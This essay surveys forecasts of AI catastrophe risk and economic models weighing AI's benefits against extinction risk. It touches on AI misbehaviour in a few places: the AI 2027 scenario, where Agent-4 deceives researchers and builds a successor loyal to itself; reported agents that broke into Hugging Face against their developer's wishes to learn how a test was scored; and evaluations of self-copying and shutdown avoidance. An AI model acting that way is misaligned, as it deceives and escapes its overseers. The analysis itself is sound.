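The AI models' answers add little independent evidence. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher figures, but Kauk doesn't claim that these models understand the danger better.

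People agree more about smaller accidents. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public 35 percent, so superforecasters are not generally complacent about AI. Some forecasters expected serious accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, as supporters of step-by-step adaptation also hope.

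### Why months of debate changed so little

The tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed when it ended, so the institute studied the disagreement more closely. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants, divided into a concerned group of experts and a sceptical group of mostly superforecasters. They discussed the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

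The concerned group's median forecast of the risk fell from 25 to 20 percent over the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31. Participants also generally understood the other side's arguments.

They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

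A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12 percent therefore can't consistently assign more than a 1.2 percent chance to new evidence raising it to 10 percent, though such evidence may well arrive. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for a related project, *Conditional Trees*, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views on AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be.

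The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would have very bad effects on humanity in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. Much of their disagreement therefore concerned how soon the danger would come. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about what advanced AI would do. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in podcast interviews. People who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and they seldom disagreed about present facts.

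Other differences may have contributed to the gap. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended meetings of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who consider a danger serious are more likely to become experts on it, so experts may be too worried as a group, though they may know something that others don't. A similar gap exists for nuclear risk. In a 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent.

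The definition of existential catastrophe also widened the gap between the groups. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a probability of 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 32 on this question and about 167 on existential catastrophe.

### Risk under a treaty and the effect of a treaty

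A single figure for the risk gives governments little help in choosing a policy. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a 20 percent forecast does not show whether any particular action would change that figure. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. These are the most directly relevant to whether institutions can make the transition safe, because governments can use them to compare the risk with and without an institution.

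The institute's 2026 panel made forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress, but not on a law or treaty. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe if progress is slow | AI catastrophe if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
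| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A treaty that slowed AI might not cut the risk by 2100 from 10 to 2 percent. If progress were slow because the technology had turned out to be difficult, AI might stay weak for decades. But if a treaty were holding back technology that was ready to advance quickly, a government could break the treaty. Forecasters on both sides still agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, which is some support for slowing down.

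Risk can be higher in futures with a treaty than in futures without one, even if the treaty reduces it. Suppose AI is highly dangerous in 20 of 100 equally likely futures and mildly dangerous in the other 80. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty when they are frightened, so they sign one in half of the highly dangerous futures and an eighth of the others. The treaty halves the risk in every future where they sign it.

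| | Highly dangerous AI | Mildly dangerous AI | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a treaty | 10 futures, 20% risk each | 10 futures, 2% risk each | 11% |
| Without a treaty | 10 futures, 40% risk each | 70 futures, 4% risk each | 8.5% |

A perfect forecaster would put the risk at 11 percent given a treaty and 8.5 percent without one. A minister who saw only those figures would wrongly conclude that treaties increase the risk. The opposite bias arises if countries sign treaties mainly when they already trust each other, because the treaty will then appear to have caused a peace that would have existed anyway.

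Forecasters have to compare futures that are alike in other respects to isolate the effect of the treaty. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) suggests that AI could do this by making many conditional forecasts at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel to forecast but not for an AI. The forecasts would still be misleading if an important condition were left out.

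*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the institute published in July 2025, reports expert forecasts of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of one killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent, still slightly above the original 0.3 percent. The last two estimates assume equally capable AI, so the difference between them gives some indication of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

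No large panel of people has made a comparable forecast for a treaty against superintelligence. The institute has begun to ask AI models about policy scenarios, but it calls those forecasts preliminary. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether models can forecast the effects of decisions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a treaty.

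### How accurate forecasters have been

Benjamin Todd compared earlier predictions with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that someone who assumed the executives' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have been fairly accurate.

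Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. However, he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

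Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for that year were mostly good. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems, forecasters expected a score of 40 percent and the best model reached 40.7 percent. On a test of hacking skills, they expected 62 percent, but the best model reached 82 percent. These forecasts covered only about a year, which may be why they held up better.

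The institute has also scored 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance.

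Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so their short-run record does not settle the argument over extinction in the experts' favour. The typical participant did no better than someone assuming nothing would change, though the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. Most importantly, participants who were accurate in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

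Superforecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress still matter, because the panel's figures imply that someone who becomes convinced progress will be rapid should put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 near 10 percent instead of 5. An early question asked experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that events best matched the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ because experts could all be certain that exactly 23 percent of panellists would choose the scenario and still give the scenario itself almost no chance.

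AI systems have become good at forecasting in general. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares teams of ten professionals and the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August in another Metaculus contest, open to both humans and AI systems. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the rankings are public.

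AI progress seems to be an exception to forecasters' success. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Researchers judge forecasters by comparing many predictions with what happened. If a forecaster says "70 percent" a hundred times, about 70 of those events should occur. Checking small probabilities takes far more predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each event a 0.1 percent chance when the real chance is 1 percent. It would take about 300 such events to have a 95 percent chance that even one happens and reveals the mistake.

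Human extinction can happen only once, so the forecasts cannot be tested on repeated cases, and a catastrophe may leave nobody to assess them. A safe outcome would barely distinguish the two sides. If there is no existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics in the institute's study will have given a 99.88 percent chance to what happened and the concerned group 80 percent, which would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

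Short-term forecasting also takes a different skill from forecasting extinction. Many short-term questions are about whether a trend will continue or something unusual will happen this year, and the unusual event usually doesn't happen. A forecast of extinction depends on how systems that don't yet exist will behave and whether people could stop them, and experience forecasting elections or oil prices gives little guidance on either.

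*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, calls such figures "pseudo-quantification" and concludes that governments should not rely on them. The difference between 0.12 and 20 percent in the institute's study is strong evidence for this view. But unreliable estimates don't show that the danger is small, and a government that ignores them still has to act on some judgment of the risk, even if it never states one. The figures are too rough to show that an institution keeps the risk below a limit such as 1 percent. They are more useful for comparing policies, provided the same people estimate the risk under each, because a forecaster who overestimates every risk may still judge correctly which of two policies is safer.

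### The two endings of "AI 2027"

Scenario writers describe one possible future in detail instead of estimating a probability. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. That September, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. The news leaks in October, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

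The scenario AI 2027 includes a "race" ending in which an AI called Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. People gradually hand over more power to AI because everything seems to be going well. In 2030, AI uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but this ending requires a good deal to go right:

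- Researchers notice the deception while they can still shut the model down.
- The committee accepts a delay even though China is close behind.
- The American government gives OpenBrain its competitors' computing power, so that the United States keeps its lead.
- Researchers solve the most urgent alignment problems within months.
- The United States and China reach an agreement that their AI systems help to negotiate and enforce.

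If each of these had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 percent chance. That isn't an estimate of humanity's chances of survival, since there are other ways to survive, and adding details to a story always makes it less likely. The slowdown ending avoids one catastrophe, but it also leaves the committee with enormous power, which creates a serious risk of another. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend either course.

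Todd reports that events have so far moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the decision about Agent-4 would come between about January and November 2028. Earnings have run ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, moved its forecasts earlier again.

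An accurate timeline is little evidence that the scenario's endings are right. The worst events depend on advanced models being deceptive, and sales and test scores can follow the predicted path whether or not they are. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked together against their developer's wishes, but apparently to learn how a test was scored, a much more limited aim than taking over the world.

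Scenarios may be more useful for testing plans than for predicting events. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures and leaves out any new British policy, so that officials can see how a proposal would work in each. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts in the same way, just as military planners prepare for an invasion without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, such as AI taking over more than half of AI research.

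## Whether a large gain justifies a risk of catastrophe

If no institution can guarantee safety, anyone who builds superintelligence accepts some risk of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. Forecasters' estimates of that risk range from about one in a thousand to one in five. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth accepting for cures, longer lives and higher incomes.

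### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance of catastrophe, V(AI) the value of the AI future if all goes well, and V(safe) the value of a safer path. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × V(AI) on average. It is better than the safer path only if

(1 − p) × V(AI) > V(safe), or p < 1 − V(safe)/V(AI).

Bostrom applies this rule to remaining years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence raised that to 1,400 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If it raised the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

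The limit is lower if some catastrophes are worse than death. For example, if a permanent tyranny counted as −20 years, the limit in the second case would fall from 33 to 25 percent.

The choice of which safer path to compare against matters even more, because people could also build superintelligence later. Suppose they could wait ten years and then launch it with a 5 percent risk. About 78 percent of people now alive would survive the wait, and the average person could expect about 1,045 years of life. Launching now would be better only if the risk were below about 25 percent, rather than the 97 percent that applies if the alternative is never building it. Comparing AI now with no AI ever makes large risks look far more acceptable than they are to people who can wait.

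### Growth against extinction

The best-known attempt to weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), by the economist Charles Jones. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone.

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and they should switch it off immediately. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up", but they show how a small disagreement about risk can reverse the decision.

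As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, and staying alive becomes relatively more valuable. They should stop accepting a 1 percent risk of catastrophe once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra income declines, which economists measure with gamma (γ). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

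With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

In Jones's second model the whole risk comes at once, when people start using the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 percent a year and people would live for 100 years on average.

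| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures for infinite income are low because well-being has a ceiling. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions put well-being today at 6 and its maximum at 7. Even infinite income could add only one unit, so the break-even rule gives a limit on acceptable risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. The limit in the table is half that because incomes would also grow without AI, which would give people part of the same gain anyway.

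Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk because the value of extra years, unlike that of extra wealth, isn't subject to this ceiling. If AI doubled life expectancy and changed nothing else, someone who cared equally about all years would accept a risk of up to 50 percent (1 − 1/2). Jones's limits are lower mainly because his model gives less weight to distant years.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. If extinction is worse, the limits should be lower. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. After he corrected an error in the code in 2025, pausing turned out to be the best choice under some assumptions.

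### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask nearly the same question and accept far less risk. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year and that people discount the future by 3 percent a year. At their preferred γ of 1.5, they would build transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. The limit would be 45 percent if γ were 1, and about one in 100,000 if γ were 2, the baseline in Growiec's February 2026 talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

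Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones mostly because of how they measure well-being. Jones chooses his scale to match the value Americans place on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner start theirs at subsistence, the least a person needs to survive. On their scale, with γ at 1.5, the average person already has about 99.5 percent of the greatest possible well-being, so even enormous wealth can justify almost no risk.

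Growiec and Prettner's published limits on acceptable risk imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is very hard to believe. Jones estimates that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the least developed countries, and people there survive. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, Growiec and Prettner's formula would give a limit of about 6 percent instead of 0.28 percent. Their result is therefore weak evidence that society should refuse nearly any risk, although 6 percent is still strict compared with many estimates of the danger.

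They also calculate how much consumption people in a prosperous AI future should give up to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Even with γ at 1, the answer is 87.5 percent every year, forever. That would leave people with an eighth of their consumption, but at 30 percent growth consumption rises eightfold in seven years, so they would be only about seven years behind.

### How much to spend on safety

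These models agree much more about safety spending than about whether to go ahead. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, or about 5 percent of national output a year when spread over two decades. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 percent of output a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

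All this depends on whether the spending works. One percent of American output is roughly $300 billion. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death for 340 million Americans by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $340 billion. A year's spending would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about that much. Nobody can measure such a small change, but safety research does not have to be very productive to justify far more money.

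### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence compares the decision with risky heart surgery and considers only people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that the calculation should include those deaths too. His life expectancy figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year.

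He then asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's wait, which nearly cancels the gain in safety, so the best wait is eight months. The table gives the best wait in other cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
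|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People should wait longest when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough.

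Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3 percent, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best again, but if people are also slightly averse to gambling with their lifespans, the best wait is 4.4 years. Nobody knows these values well enough to choose among the answers.

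In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If medicine greatly slowed ageing without superintelligence, a much longer wait would be acceptable.

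He doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. An early pause might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. One that exempted national security could move AI development into secret military projects. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong reader expected people to quote the paper's calculations as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

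The simple rule also has a repugnant consequence. It depends only on average life expectancy, so it makes no difference whether everyone faces a 97 percent chance of death or 97 percent of people certainly die. If the surviving 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost nobody would accept such a bargain, so a longer average life is not enough to justify a launch. Bostrom's models do show that delay has a downside, which supporters of a pause should take into account.

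### Future generations

The answer is very different if people who might live later count as much as those alive today. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A ten-year delay in reaching a better future would take up one part in 100,000 of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 of a percentage point. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

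In Jones's model, if AI brings only higher incomes, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people give more weight to the future. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. The model again compares AI now with no AI ever. A safer launch in a century would give nearly all of those generations the same long lives, so the result is a poor reason to hurry.

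Philosophers have long disagreed about whether possible people should count. Some think nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it. Others think the loss of everyone who could have lived would be by far the worst part of extinction.

Governments may not need to settle this question. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of present citizens, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

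### The precautionary view

Others reject the gamble. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. With so much at stake, they write, "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence". They see no hurry to build superintelligence and call for a pause.

Taken literally, their standard would rule out everything. They concede that people have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs, so no evidence about AI could meet it. Waiting also carries risk, as Bostrom argues.

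A weaker version of the precautionary view, which is much easier to defend, would make developers show that the risk is below a stated limit, instead of making everyone else show that it is above that limit. This is reasonable because the odds are disputed and a needless delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. It would allow superintelligence eventually, and the remaining dispute would be about where to set the limit.

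### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in these models ranges from one in 100,000 to 97 percent, and estimates of the actual risk also vary widely. A 5 percent risk would be far too high in Growiec and Prettner's model, about the maximum in Jones's model when γ is 2, and low enough for an immediate launch in most of Bostrom's cases. Calculating a single best answer is therefore not very useful to a government.

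Policy analysts can instead test each option against several scenarios and look for one that does reasonably well in all of them. The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| Option | AI turns out to be safe | AI turns out to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 10 |
| Slower development with tests | 90 | 70 |
| Long halt | 40 | 75 |

If q is the chance that AI is dangerous, the average score is 100 − 90q for full speed, 90 − 20q for slower development and 40 + 35q for a long halt. Slower development has the highest average when q is between about 14 and 91 percent, so someone who puts the danger at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can agree on it.

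Analysts also compare regret, the difference between an option's score and the best score possible in the same future. The largest regret is 65 for full speed, 60 for a long halt and 10 for slower development, and comparing these figures doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

The method moves some of the disagreement from the probabilities to the scores. If companies evaded the tests or a rival overtook them, slower development might score 30 instead of 70 when AI is dangerous, which would raise its largest regret to 45. People who distrust governments or fear China will fill in the table differently. But whether tests would work is easier to argue about than the probability of extinction.

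Waiting can also help by providing information. With the original scores and an even chance that AI is dangerous, slower development averages 80. If a perfect test could first show whether AI was dangerous, people could choose a halt or full speed accordingly and average 87.5. The test would be worth a delay that lowered the average by less than 7.5 points. The case for radical optionality rests on similar reasoning.

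Real tests would be much less informative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. If the risk is equally likely to be 10 or 80 percent and doesn't change between tests, three passes raise the probability that the risk is 10 percent to about 99 percent. But if the two possibilities are 10 and 20 percent, three passes raise that probability only to about 59 percent. Tests like these can expose an extremely dangerous system, but they can't show whether a system is fairly dangerous or safe enough.

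Better information can also reduce what customers lose to caution. In the policy that Gan designed to limit both risk and delay, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. Its computing power keeps growing, so it can later follow its original path with a smaller share of that power. If regulators must allow for the least productive safety research at which the policy works, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If regulators knew that safety research was as productive as the central estimate, they could limit the loss to 4.1 percent.

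Information has value only if someone can act on it. A company that will launch its system regardless of the test results gains nothing by running the tests. Some facts about powerful systems may also be discoverable only after somebody builds one, so learning can itself be dangerous.

### Who may take the risk for everyone

A heart patient chooses his own operation. A developer that launches superintelligence makes the choice for eight billion people, including those who would refuse.

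People would not all accept the same level of risk. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years of life. By the break-even rule, a person with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71 percent, but a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22 percent. Children have more to lose, and they cannot vote. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving them priority would favour moving faster.

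The people who decide may be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest little fear of such risks and who may feel that competition forces them to act. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A developer who also expected wealth and fame would find the gamble even more attractive.

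Opinion polls give little sign that the public has agreed to take this risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), by the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

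The pollsters did not ask whether people would accept a particular risk of extinction in return for longer lives, and some worried respondents might say yes. Even if most did, that would not amount to public consent, since a majority cannot simply consent for a minority whose lives would also be at risk. But the answers are good evidence against the claim that the public already supports the gamble.

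Requiring everyone's consent would make almost any policy impossible. Societies allow cars and power stations although some people object, and if AI development is halted, people who die of diseases it could have cured will not have consented to the halt either. Governments usually justify such risks by spreading the benefits, compensating the victims and letting voters change the rules. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate and no later vote, so the decision to take that risk needs much stronger public support. An elected legislature that debated and set a limit on the risk would have a better claim to decide than a company's board, though if Congress set it, American voters would still be choosing for the other 96 percent of humanity. Even the EU's voluntary code for AI developers lets each company define what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.
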